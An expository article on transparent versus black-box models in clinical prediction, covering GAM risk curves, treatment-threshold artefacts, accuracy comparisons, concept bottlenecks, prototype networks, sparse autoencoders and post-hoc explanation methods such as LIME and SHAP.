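A transparent model's curves can be surprising even when every feature is familiar. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the term for age is flat at about -0.27 up to age 50. It then rises, slowly at first, passes zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. In the model, an 86-year-old therefore has about 1.4 times the odds of death of an otherwise identical 70-year-old. The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86, which nobody had predicted.

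Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 is related to retirement, because many patients would have stopped working at around 65. Retirement may change how active people are, what insurance they have and how soon they see a doctor, which matters because pneumonia responds well to antibiotics if treatment starts in time. The error bars are fairly narrow at this age, so the jump may be real. The retirement explanation is less certain, because Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, starts at 65 and should lower the risk by making early treatment easier.

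They suggest that the jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it. The jump could also be an artefact of the model, since the error bars are wider there. Beyond 85 the risk hardly rises. Perhaps treatment works equally well at all these ages, or very old patients die of other conditions first, or the risk does rise and the model failed to learn it. They think the drop above 100, which Wang and colleagues later flattened, is probably due to overfitting, but mention that a few people with unusual genes may age well.

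The curve alone cannot show which of these many hypotheses is correct. Caruana and colleagues propose training the model on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists. That would help to rule out chance, but not a fault of the algorithm, because tree-based models produced false jumps in blood pressure when Chang and colleagues tested them on a smooth curve.

But these questions arose only because the model could fit a flexible curve to age. In the 1990s study, medical experts divided age into ten bands, including 64 to 68 and 84 to 88. Both jumps fall inside a band, so a model with one weight per band could not have shown either. When Caruana and colleagues trained their model on the experts' bands for age and the other measurements, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which suggests the bands discarded some real information.

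### Steps at round numbers

Ten years later, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, based a method on such oddities. They reasoned that round numbers have no biological significance but doctors use them to decide on treatment, so a sudden change in mortality at a round number probably comes from treatment.

Suppose that without treatment the risk of death rises steadily with creatinine, from 10% at a level of 2 to 20% at 3 and 30% at 4, and that a treatment holds the risk at 15% whatever the level. Everyone above 2.5 would benefit, because their untreated risk is higher than 15%. If doctors treat only patients above 3.5, recorded mortality climbs to 25% just below 3.5 and then drops abruptly to 15%, and patients between 2.5 and 3.5 die more often than they would with treatment. If doctors follow the limit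 only loosely, mortality rises and then falls gradually around it. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight combinations of treatment effect and doctors' behaviour, and sorted all the resulting irregularities in the risk curves into jumps and reversals of direction.

They then trained tree-based GAMs on real patients and automatically searched the curves for jumps and reversals. To test a jump, the program replaces it with a straight line and measures how much worse the model fits the recorded deaths. To find a reversal, it looks for places where risk stops rising and starts to fall. It ignores dips, because most measurements have a healthy range in the middle.

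This method was applied to three datasets covering decades of intensive care at one American hospital. In all three, risk rose as blood sodium went above the healthy range of 135 to 145, but fell from 150 upwards. The model gave patients above 155 a lower risk than patients at 145. Treatment records showed that doctors gave more water and electrolytes from about 150 upwards. For creatinine, the risk in the newest data was highest between 3 and 5 and fell at higher levels, while the use of continuous dialysis increased sharply at 3 and again at 6.

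Some of the steps faded over the years. In the oldest data, risk jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. These jumps smoothed out in later data, though a jump at 80 remained. The steep rise in risk as blood urea nitrogen increased from 20 to 35 also shrank. Human biology can't have changed much in that time, so these changes suggest the steps came from medical practice, although the mix of patients may have changed too.

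The treatment records make this evidence stronger than the age curve alone because they provide a separate check on what happened near each step. However, the match for creatinine is only rough, and patients on long-term dialysis could lower the average risk at the top of the curve even if treatment in intensive care had no effect on it. These patients have very high creatinine even on an ordinary day, and may be in intensive care for something less dangerous than sudden kidney failure.

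A plateau can also depend on which patients researchers study. *Predictive performance of blood urea nitrogen, cystatin C, and their ratio* examined deaths from sepsis in China. In one group of patients, risk rose with blood urea nitrogen up to 20.7 mmol/L (about 58 mg/dL) and then levelled off. In a separate group, the relation was roughly a straight line.

### Why a readable curve is not a causal effect

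Someone who read the sodium curve as cause and effect would conclude that a patient at 145 would be safer at 155. Lengerich and colleagues warn that an automated system could make the same mistake with creatinine and withhold treatment to keep the level high. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) traces the asthma error to the label. The label recorded deaths under the care each patient received, but the doctors needed to know the risk if every patient received the same care.

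The meaning of a curve also depends on the other features in the model, because each curve compares patients who are alike in all of those features. The pneumonia model has separate terms for kidney function and the number of other diseases, so the age curve leaves out the harm that old age does by weakening the kidneys or bringing on other diseases. In Caruana and colleagues' hospital readmission model, which has 3,956 features, the largest increase for age is only +0.03, but this does not mean that ageing is nearly harmless. They attribute the small increase partly to the thousands of more specific features and partly to hospitals not discharging people whom they expect back within a month.

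If researchers add or remove a feature and retrain the model, the curves of correlated features change. Urea and creatinine, for example, both rise when the kidneys fail. If they always rose together, a model would make the same predictions whether it added 0.8 to the log odds for high urea and nothing for high creatinine, did the reverse, or added 0.4 for each. But a researcher who read only the first version might look for a way that urea damages the body, while one who read only the second might ignore urea. In real data, the division of the 0.8 depends on the patients with only one high value, and if there are few of them, a new sample can reverse it. A different algorithm can also change the curves, as Chang and colleagues found with GAMs of almost equal accuracy, so researchers can't use accuracy to determine which curve describes the disease.

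A jump in risk at a treatment threshold can be better evidence of a cause than a smooth slope. A patient with a creatinine of 3.4 is much like a patient with 3.6. If doctors treat only the second, and such patients die less often, the treatment is probably the reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It works only if treatment changes sharply at the threshold and nothing else does. Lengerich and colleagues use their curves to find places worth investigating, and write that definitive causal claims will require prospective studies.

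### Hypotheses from black boxes

A black box can also lead to a hypothesis if people study its predictions systematically. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan set out a procedure for this in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). As an example, they trained a network to predict from defendants' police photographs whether American judges would jail them before trial. The photographs alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions.

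To find out what the network had picked up, the researchers used an image generator to alter faces so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. People who were asked to describe the difference between pairs of these faces mentioned how well groomed the person looked and how full the face was. Others then rated real photographs for these two qualities, and the ratings helped predict judges' decisions beyond what race and other known factors explained. This produced a testable hypothesis without anyone having to read the network's numbers. It did not prove that grooming itself sways judges, since grooming may go along with something else they notice in court.

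In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise sex from photographs of the retina. They studied after-the-fact visualisations of what had influenced the network and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine of these were significant in a separate set of photographs, and five of the nine were confirmed in yet another set. Among other differences, men's retinas had longer vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic disc.

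The last of these fits Yamashita's regression, in which women's retinas reflected more green and blue light. Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, they did no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards they did better by 2.63 standard deviations.

The network may not have used the five differences, because the visualisations could have misrepresented its calculation. This does not matter for knowledge of the eye, because the researchers tested each idea on new photographs without relying on the network. Even a wrong explanation of the model could have led them to a true fact about retinas. When a doctor uses an explanation to decide whether to trust one prediction, there is no such separate test.

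Holland, Kaye and colleagues looked for signs of age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, in retinal scans of 3,456 adults. They trained a network without giving it any diagnoses, sorted the scans into 30 groups according to the network's internal numbers, and asked two teams of retina specialists to describe what the scans in each group had in common. Both teams found clear features in 27 groups, 23 of which were related to the disease. Seven of these matched signs that doctors already use to grade it. The other 16 showed combinations or subtypes that the grading systems do not include, some of them previously unknown. Researchers still have to show that these help to predict or explain the disease in other patients.

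### From a pattern to a treatment

Doctors depend most on transparency when they want to confirm what they know. A doctor can check the effects of cancer and kidney failure in a readable model within a few minutes, but with a black box she has to vary the inputs and watch the output. If the input is an image, she first has to know what to vary.

Finding new hypotheses depends less on having a readable model. Readable models are the simpler route when the data consist of named measurements, such as age or sodium. For images, it has been more productive so far to use a black box and have people describe the patterns it detects. Either way, someone has to name the pattern and find it again in new patients, after which clinicians can use it without the model. For example, the ophthalmologists whom Delavari and colleagues trained can look for a darker area around the optic disc without a computer.

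Even a perfectly readable model does not replace an experiment for establishing causes. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that wider use of treatments such as continuous dialysis could help patients with lower creatinine. Doctors had already tested a related idea in STARRT-AKI, a trial published in 2020. They randomly assigned about 3,000 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury to start dialysis early or to wait until they clearly needed it. About 44% of patients in both groups died within 90 days. The trial did not single out patients near the peak of the creatinine curve, so some of them might still benefit from earlier treatment, but the curve alone is not a good enough reason to give it.

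## How much accuracy does a transparent model give up?

Whether a transparent model predicts less accurately than a black box depends mostly on the data, though many developers assume that it does. A readable formula is fairly easy to build from age, blood pressure and laboratory results, but much harder to build from the pixels of an image.

### Tables of patient records

Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on their pneumonia records and on the larger dataset they used to predict readmission. Three of the methods are transparent, and the other two, boosted trees and a random forest, are black boxes. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of patients.

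| Method | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosting | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Logistic regression scored 0.031 lower than boosting at predicting readmission. Replacing its straight lines with curves, which doctors can read about as easily as lines, closed about seven eighths of that gap, and adding pairs of features closed nearly all the rest. Most of the loss therefore came from the straight lines.

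On pneumonia, the GA2M had the highest AUC, but it led boosting by only 0.008. At the overall death rate, about 470 of the 4,352 test patients would have died. With so few deaths, each AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.02 either way. The differences between AUCs are more certain, because all five methods were tested on the same patients, but such a small lead is better described as a tie. Some of the researchers had also helped to develop the GA2M, and people tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. The readmission model matched boosting, but its formula was too long for anyone to read in full.

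Accuracy can depend more on which transparent model is chosen than on whether the model is transparent or a black box. *A Factored Generalized Additive Model for Clinical Decision Support* (Cui, Fritz and colleagues, 2019) compared models that predicted kidney injury after surgery in 106,872 patients at a hospital in St Louis. A single decision tree had an AUC of 0.580, little better than chance. A deep neural network scored 0.787, logistic regression 0.794, a GAM built from one-feature trees 0.803 and a random forest 0.820. The paper's own model scored highest, at 0.824. It adds up curves for the measurements taken during surgery, but a neural network sets the weight of each curve from the patient's age, illnesses and other fixed traits. A doctor can plot the curves for one patient but can't read the whole formula.

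In a 2019 review, Christodoulou and colleagues pooled 282 comparisons of logistic regression and machine learning from 71 clinical studies. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the two methods had the same average AUC, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way for an AUC near 0.80. In the other 137, machine learning appeared to do better, by enough to raise an AUC from 0.80 to 0.85. Much of that advantage probably came from faulty testing, since flexible models gain more apparent accuracy than rigid ones when information about the test patients leaks into training.

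The review covers only studies published up to August 2017 and compares only AUCs. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that 56 of the 71 studies did not report whether estimated risks matched observed ones, and that only one examined whether the model would lead to better decisions. An average difference of zero can also hide datasets on which one type of model performs clearly better.

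Other pooled results favour the black boxes. *Empirical analyses and simulations showed that different machine and statistical learning methods* cites a benchmark by Couronné and colleagues in which the AUC of random forests was on average 0.041 higher than that of logistic regression across 243 datasets. It also cites a review of ten studies of trauma patients, in which the AUC was 0.91 for neural networks and 0.89 for logistic regression. Apart from a single tree, logistic regression is the most rigid of the transparent models above. On Caruana and colleagues' readmission data, fitting curves instead of straight lines would have closed most of a similar gap.

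Peterson and colleagues gave their transparent method some of that flexibility and tested it on 110 public datasets, many of them not medical. The formula can include squares of features and products of two features as well as the features themselves, but the method requires stronger evidence to add a square or product. On datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, its average AUC was 0.859, compared with 0.853 for boosted trees, 0.851 for random forests and 0.834 for neural networks. On datasets with a numerical outcome, random forests did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance.

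These results are less reassuring than they look. In about a fifth of the yes-or-no datasets, the transparent method was more than 5% worse than the best method. That allowance is generous, since 5% of an AUC of 0.86 is 0.043, more than the gap between logistic regression and boosting on readmission. The yes-or-no datasets were also small, with about 600 records on average. Peterson and colleagues left out datasets with more than 50 features or at least 10,000 records, where black boxes might do best, and ran every method with little tuning.

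One of the failures came from a software filter rather than from transparency. On a dataset about sleep apnoea, the transparent method explained 38% of the variation in the outcome, while a random forest explained 96%. The researchers then found that their software had discarded every product of two features before training because these products hardly varied. With the filter switched off, their method explained 91% of the variation in cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back parts of the training data.

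Simple models often predict about as well as flexible ones on tabular clinical data. Hu and colleagues explain that these datasets tend to be small and noisy, with a few well-chosen features that mostly raise or lower risk steadily. Such data contain few complicated patterns for a flexible model to find, and it can easily mistake chance patterns for real ones. A flexible model also needs data from more patients. In one study that Hu and colleagues cite, a random forest needed over 20 times as many cases of the outcome per feature as logistic regression to give stable results.

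### Foundation models for tables

TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, may change how much accuracy a transparent model gives up on small datasets. Its developers trained it once on a huge number of artificial tables. A hospital gives it the records of past patients and a new patient, and it returns a prediction without further training. *TabPFN* (2025), an analysis for statisticians, interprets this as approximate Bayesian inference. In effect, the model averages over many ways the table could have arisen and gives more weight to those that fit the records. In the paper's experiments, TabPFN sometimes beat the lasso, a transparent form of regression that drops weak features, even when the data met the lasso's assumptions.

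TabPFN's developers first claimed a wide lead over all earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026) states that models of this kind have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. Medical researchers have adopted the model quickly. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists uses that include diagnosing stroke, predicting the spread of lung cancer to the lymph nodes and setting doses of the antibiotic vancomycin.

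The clinical comparisons are more mixed. *RAD-TFM* (2026) reports results on two versions of a heart-scan dataset that others had already reduced to a table of numbers. On one version, the standard TabPFN had an AUC of 0.852 and logistic regression 0.780. On the other, the scores were 0.935 and 0.928, and a random forest beat both with 0.951. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3, the newest version, with boosted trees. TabPFN-3 was slightly ahead on small diabetes and heart datasets, but by less than the spread between runs. On two large intensive-care databases, it scored lower than the trees, with 0.792 against 0.819 on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other.

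A lead of 0.07 over logistic regression would matter to patients, but it may again be mostly because logistic regression fits only straight lines. A more useful test would compare TabPFN with a GAM or GA2M on the same clinical tables. TabPFN is also harder to interpret than boosted trees. It makes each prediction by passing the records of all the past patients through a large network, so it has no formula for the disease to print out.

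### Rudin's claim and the Rashomon argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for the accuracy of readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She accepts that a black box may be more accurate on a particular dataset, but argues that there is often no significant difference when the data consist of meaningful features, and that developers who assume a loss never try to build a transparent model. She allows that some task may require a complete black box but writes that she has not encountered one. In a later survey, Rudin and colleagues concede that making a model very short almost always reduces its accuracy.

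Part of her case is that reading a model helps people improve it. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and correcting these improved the predictions far more. But nobody repeated the project with a black box, so the size of the benefit from using transparent models is unknown. The doctors in Münster also found a fault in their data by reading a model, but removing the suspect single-feature curves hardly changed its AUC.

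Rudin also gives a technical reason to expect that accurate transparent models exist. It is named after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

1. A finite set of records cannot single out one best model. Many models make about equally few errors, though they work differently.
2. The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen family F whose error is within a small margin ε of the lowest: R(ε) = {f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}.
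3. If this set is large and its members make different predictions, it covers a wide part of the family.
4. Simple models are spread throughout the family, so many complicated models have a simple one close by that predicts nearly the same.
5. A large Rashomon set therefore probably contains a simple model, which is by definition almost as accurate as the best.

Suppose 1,000 simple models are scattered at random through the family and the Rashomon set takes up 1% of it. The chance that none of them falls in the set is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the set takes up only 1 part in 100,000, the chance that at least one simple model falls in it is about 1%.

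The calculation depends on the scattering in step 4. If the simple models all make similar predictions, they are clustered in one part of the family, and even a large Rashomon set can contain none of them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that simpler models exist in the set, but only under stated assumptions. A hospital can't easily check these assumptions for its own data, so the argument gives it a good reason to look for a transparent model but doesn't guarantee that it will find one. Even if one exists, finding it may take too long.

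Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the set is often large in fields like health care. They measure it by the Rashomon ratio, the share of the family that belongs to the set, and argue that noisier data lead to larger ratios. Death within 30 days, for example, is a noisy outcome because it depends on many events that no record contains. Complicated models do badly on held-back patients when outcomes are this noisy, so analysts turn to a smaller family of simpler models. The ratio rises partly because of this choice, since good models make up a larger share of the smaller family.

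One of Peterson and colleagues' datasets has no noise. It has ten yes-or-no features, and the outcome is positive exactly when an even number of five particular features are present. No single feature or pair of features helps predict the outcome. The transparent method had an AUC of 0.500, the same as guessing, while a neural network reached 0.990. Boosted trees also failed, with 0.443. The true rule can be stated in one sentence, but the family of formulas that the transparent method could search did not include it, and the researchers used a random forest to find which five features mattered. Peterson and colleagues suspect that someone designed the dataset to defeat transparent methods, and few diseases are likely to follow such a rule.

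### A points score learned from data

Doctors have traditionally built points scores by choosing a few features, fitting a regression and rounding the weights. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months doing this by hand, adding and removing features and rounding. A program called RiskSLIM searches for the best score directly. It minimises the average error plus a penalty for each feature used, and the points must be whole numbers from -10 to 10.

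With 20 features and 21 possible values for each, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ candidate scores, too many to test one by one. RiskSLIM computes a limit on how well any score in a region of candidates could do. If that limit is worse than the best score found so far, RiskSLIM discards the region. When no regions remain, the program has proved that no better score exists under the developer's conditions. Rudin and colleagues report that this works within an hour for thousands of patients and tens of features, but becomes difficult for much larger problems.

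In 2017, Struck, Ustun and colleagues used RiskSLIM to create 2HELPS2B, a score that estimates a hospital patient's risk of a seizure during electroencephalogram (EEG) monitoring of the brain's electrical activity. Many seizures in critically ill patients cause no visible movement, so doctors have to decide whom to monitor and for how long.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Earlier seizure | 1 |
| Isolated spikes typical of epilepsy | 1 |
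| One of three specified repeating patterns | 1 |
| Repeating pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| Extra features that make a repeating pattern look more like a seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic bursts | 2 |

A doctor subtracts 3 from the total to get the log odds, then converts them to a risk. A patient with an earlier seizure and isolated spikes has 2 points, log odds of -1 and a risk of 27%. Brief rhythmic bursts would raise her total to 4 and her risk to 73%. A patient with no points has a risk of about 5%. The score had an AUC of 0.82 in validation. In a later validation study, Struck and colleagues proposed that an hour of monitoring is enough for patients with no points and that those with 2 or more need at least 24 hours.

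A black box could still exceed an AUC of 0.82 on the same recordings. The score is readable because a specialist has already turned hours of brain waves into named findings. A transparent model for X-rays or photographs also needs someone or something to turn the image into named findings.

### Findings first: concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model trains a network to name the findings. The first stage looks at the image and gives a score for each item on a fixed list, such as "bone spur" or "narrowed joint". The second stage calculates the answer from those scores alone and can be as simple as a logistic regression. Training usually minimises

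error in the answer + λ × error in the findings,

where the developer chooses λ. With a large λ, the scores have to match the findings that radiologists recorded. With a small one, the computer can bend the scores if that improves the answer.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The model predicted ten findings from each X-ray, then used them to predict the radiologist's grade of arthritis on a four-step scale. Its typical error was 0.42 of a grade, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.44. A doctor could also correct the model's findings, and when the researchers replaced two of them with the radiologist's own, the typical error fell to about 0.3.

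Knee grading was an easy case because radiologists derive the grade from bone spurs and joint narrowing, which were both on the list. The design was less successful at identifying 200 species of birds. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, compared with 19.9% for a bottleneck model with both stages trained together and 24.0% for one with the stages trained separately. A list of findings would also have been a handicap in Pierson and colleagues' study of knee pain, where the network apparently used damage that the grading criteria leave out.

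Skin images give a clearer example of lost accuracy. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou adapted networks that others had trained so that they predicted from a list of skin findings, such as a blue-white veil over a mole. The AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.95 on one collection of images and from 0.82 to 0.74 on another. The researchers then added a second component that bypassed the list to correct the remaining errors, which raised the AUC on the second collection to 0.80. This recovered most of the lost accuracy but made the model less transparent, because a doctor can't read the added component.

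Even a successful bottleneck is transparent only in how it gets from the findings to the grade. A doctor can see that the model reported a narrowed joint and how much this added to the grade, but not how the network produced that finding, which may have been based on traces of the hospital's scanner in the image. She can still compare the finding with the image, which is an advantage over seeing only a grade. Developers also need training images on which experts have marked every finding, and few hospitals have them.

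### Information that leaks through the scores

The score for a finding can also carry other information, such as which hospital took the film, so the model can still use the hospital as a shortcut. Suppose that a network for pneumonia gives "cloudy patch" a score of 0.90 on films from a hospital with many cases and 0.80 on equally cloudy films from a hospital with few. A radiologist would agree with both scores, since the patch is there. But if the second stage multiplies the score by 20, the difference of 0.10 adds 2.0 to the log odds and makes the predicted odds of pneumonia 7.4 times as high for the first hospital's films.

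Computer scientists call this leakage. It arises because a score between 0 and 1 can hold more information than a yes or no, and training reinforces any extra information that improves the answer. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that the scores carry information beyond the named concepts, and that the obvious remedies do not fully prevent it. Leakage may therefore account for some of the advantage of training both stages together, as with the birds.

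Rounding every concept score to yes or no removes most of the room for leakage. It also removes legitimate information, such as the network's uncertainty about a faint patch, and accuracy usually drops. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), attribute much of the drop to concept lists that omit findings the answer depends on. One of their remedies is to let the model learn a few additional yes-or-no concepts. This recovers accuracy, but someone has to study the additional concepts to find out what they mean.

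A developer can check for leakage by replacing the model's scores with an expert's yes-or-no findings. If the answers get worse even where the model and the expert agreed on every finding, the second stage was using information in the scores beyond the findings themselves.

### Comparing an image with stored examples

Prototype networks can classify images without a list of findings. During training, as Rudin describes it, the network selects small pieces of the images as typical examples of each class. For a new image, it finds regions that resemble these prototypes, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. The doctor sees which region matched which example and how much each match contributed. Bektaş and Gönen recommend prototypes that correspond to real patients, so that a doctor can look up the record behind each one.

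Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from, but her example is bird identification. *A case-based interpretable deep learning model for classification of mass lesions in digital mammography* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to breast lumps. Radiologists judge a lump partly by its edge, and a spiky edge is more worrying than a smooth one. The network compares the edge with stored examples of each type and uses the result to estimate whether the lump is cancer. Radiologists had marked the relevant region in some of the training images, and training penalised matches outside it, which kept the network from relying on healthy tissue.

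The researchers saw no loss of accuracy in classifying the edges compared with a black box trained on the same images. This is good evidence that the design can work in radiology, though the dataset was small and the test covered only one visible feature. Radiologists also look at a lump's shape and density and at earlier mammograms before they recommend a biopsy, and a model that uses only the edge leaves these out.

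A doctor who checks a match also relies on the network's measure of similarity, which may differ from her own judgment. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed that compressing an image, which people hardly notice, could change its computed similarity to a prototype. Two breast lumps might match because both have spiky edges or because both images came from the same machine, and the display would look the same either way. By the definition used here, a prototype network is therefore only partly transparent. Rudin counts it as interpretable, and her claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate on images depends on this broader definition.

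### Reading a foundation model from inside

The largest medical models were not built to be read, but researchers have begun to look for readable parts inside them. A foundation model turns each image or piece of text into thousands of internal numbers, and a single number usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of features, of which there are many but only a few active at a time. It minimises

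error in reconstructing the internal numbers + λ × total activity of the features.

Because training penalises activity, each feature tends to specialise. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most and name it, often with the help of a language model.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They found features for pacemakers, tubes, enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs and changes since an earlier scan. To test whether the model used a feature, they strengthened or weakened it and looked for a corresponding change in the report. The report changed as expected for some features but not others.

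Nakka's *Mammo-SAE* (2025) describes features in a mammography model that were often active in regions where radiologists had marked a lump or suspicious calcium deposits. It also reports that some features unrelated to cancer influenced the model's predictions. A developer could treat such a feature as a possible shortcut and test for it on new images.

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for features related to race in the language model Gemma 2. They found one that responded to phrases such as "African American" but also to "incarceration". Turning it up made the model rate a patient as more likely to become belligerent. Turning features like this down reduced bias in simple tests but was less successful in realistic clinical tasks. It would need to work in those tasks before a hospital could edit a language model as Caruana's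 team edited the asthma term.

These methods fall well short of a transparent model. The features reconstruct the model's internal numbers only approximately, and whatever the reconstruction omits remains unexplained. A feature's name, such as "pacemaker", is a guess based on examples. Even a complete and correct list of features would describe only what the model represents at one stage of its calculation, not the formula that leads from there to the answer. The list also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same numbers from a general language model, using different random starting points, and reported in 2025 that only about 30% of the features were shared. Two teams could therefore inspect the same medical model and get largely different lists.

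### Small, real and unbridged gaps

The accuracy gap is negligible for most small or medium-sized tables of familiar measurements, if the transparent model can fit curves and interactions between a few pairs of features. A hospital that has only tried logistic regression does not yet know how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a transparent model. Rudin proposes that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. TabPFN makes this comparison more important because it may have put black boxes ahead again on small tables.

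A transparent model is less accurate when developers restrict it too much for the task. A single decision tree lost most of the available accuracy on surgical patients, and relying on a list of skin findings lowered AUC by 0.08 on one of two collections. In medical images, the loss seems small when doctors can already name everything the answer depends on, as with arthritis grades, but it can be large in other tasks, where a network might detect something that doctors have missed.

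A logistic regression on word counts from clinical notes is readable, but it treats "no sign of pneumonia" much like "sign of pneumonia". *CHiLL* (McInerney, Young and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial solution. A language model answers expert-written questions about each patient's notes, such as whether the patient had a certain condition, and a linear model uses the answers to make predictions. This linear model predicted about as well as one built on reference versions of the same features, and its weights mostly agreed with medical expectations. As in a concept bottleneck, people can read the final formula but not how the language model reached its answers.

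There is no transparent model to compare on tasks that require a written answer, such as writing a radiology report or answering an open question about a patient, because points scores and GAMs return a number. A doctor who wants a model to draft a report has to use a black box, and can only test its output or ask for an explanation afterwards.

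## Can a black box be explained after the fact instead?

Developers can keep a black box and add a second method that explains each prediction to doctors. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, report that such methods dominate clinical AI today. The best known are LIME, SHAP and heat maps. If the explanations were reliable, a hospital could have the accuracy of a black box and still find out when the model relies on a bad signal.

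### LIME: a simple formula around one patient

A formula that is too complicated to follow as a whole may behave quite simply for patients who closely resemble one another. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to build LIME, which explains one prediction at a time:

1. Describe the patient by items that can be present or absent, such as symptoms, words in a note or patches of an image.
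2. Create thousands of variants of the patient by removing some of the items at random.
3. Run the black box on every variant and record its predictions.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is smaller the less the variant resembles the patient.
5. Fit a short linear formula to the predictions, paying most attention to the variants with large weights.

The linear formula is the explanation, and the items with the largest weights in it count as the reasons for the prediction. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

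L(f, g, π) + Ω(g),

where f is the black box, π stands for the weights from step 4 and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of items. L is the weighted error, Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², added up over all variants z.

Suppose a black box gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. A patient with both symptoms has four variants: both symptoms, fever only, cough only and neither. If all four count equally, the best linear formula is -20 + 40 × fever + 40 × cough, which gives the patient a score of 60 instead of 80. If the variant with neither symptom has almost no influence on the fit, the best formula is close to -80 + 80 × fever + 80 × cough, which matches the black box for the patient and for both variants with one symptom. Changing how much that variant counts therefore doubles the weight of the fever, even though the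 patient and the black box are unchanged.

The developer chooses how quickly the weights shrink, so the explanation partly reflects that choice. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. One source is the random sampling in step 2, which can produce different reasons for the same prediction on a second run.

LIME also can't describe a cue that is missing from its list of items. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a network that recognises old-fashioned photographs by their sepia tone, which no single patch of the image can explain. The inverted black and white of Mount Sinai's emergency films was the same kind of cue.

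### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

SHAP splits the prediction itself into one contribution per feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing a payment among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from the average prediction, φ₀, and adds a number for each feature:

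prediction = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … .

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the calculation with the same fever and cough formula. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 20. A patient with both symptoms scores 80, so SHAP divides the 60-point difference between the two symptoms.

- If the fever comes first, it raises the expected score from 20 to 40, because half of the patients with a fever also have a cough. The cough then raises it from 40 to 80. The fever gets 20 points and the cough 40.
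- If the cough comes first, the cough gets 20 points and the fever 40.
- SHAP averages over both orders and gives each symptom 30 points: 20 + 30 + 30 = 80.

With M features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

S runs through every set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the expected prediction given only the values of those features. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

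The sum looks like a GAM, but it holds for only one patient. If someone entered the cough by mistake, a doctor who subtracts its 30 points gets a score of 50, while the black box would score the corrected record 0. In a GAM, she could subtract the cough's contribution and get the correct score.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must receive zero, and a feature's contribution must never fall when the model changes so that the feature matters more. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes as given what the model predicts when some features are unknown. Someone has to decide how to define that prediction, and the choice affects the result.

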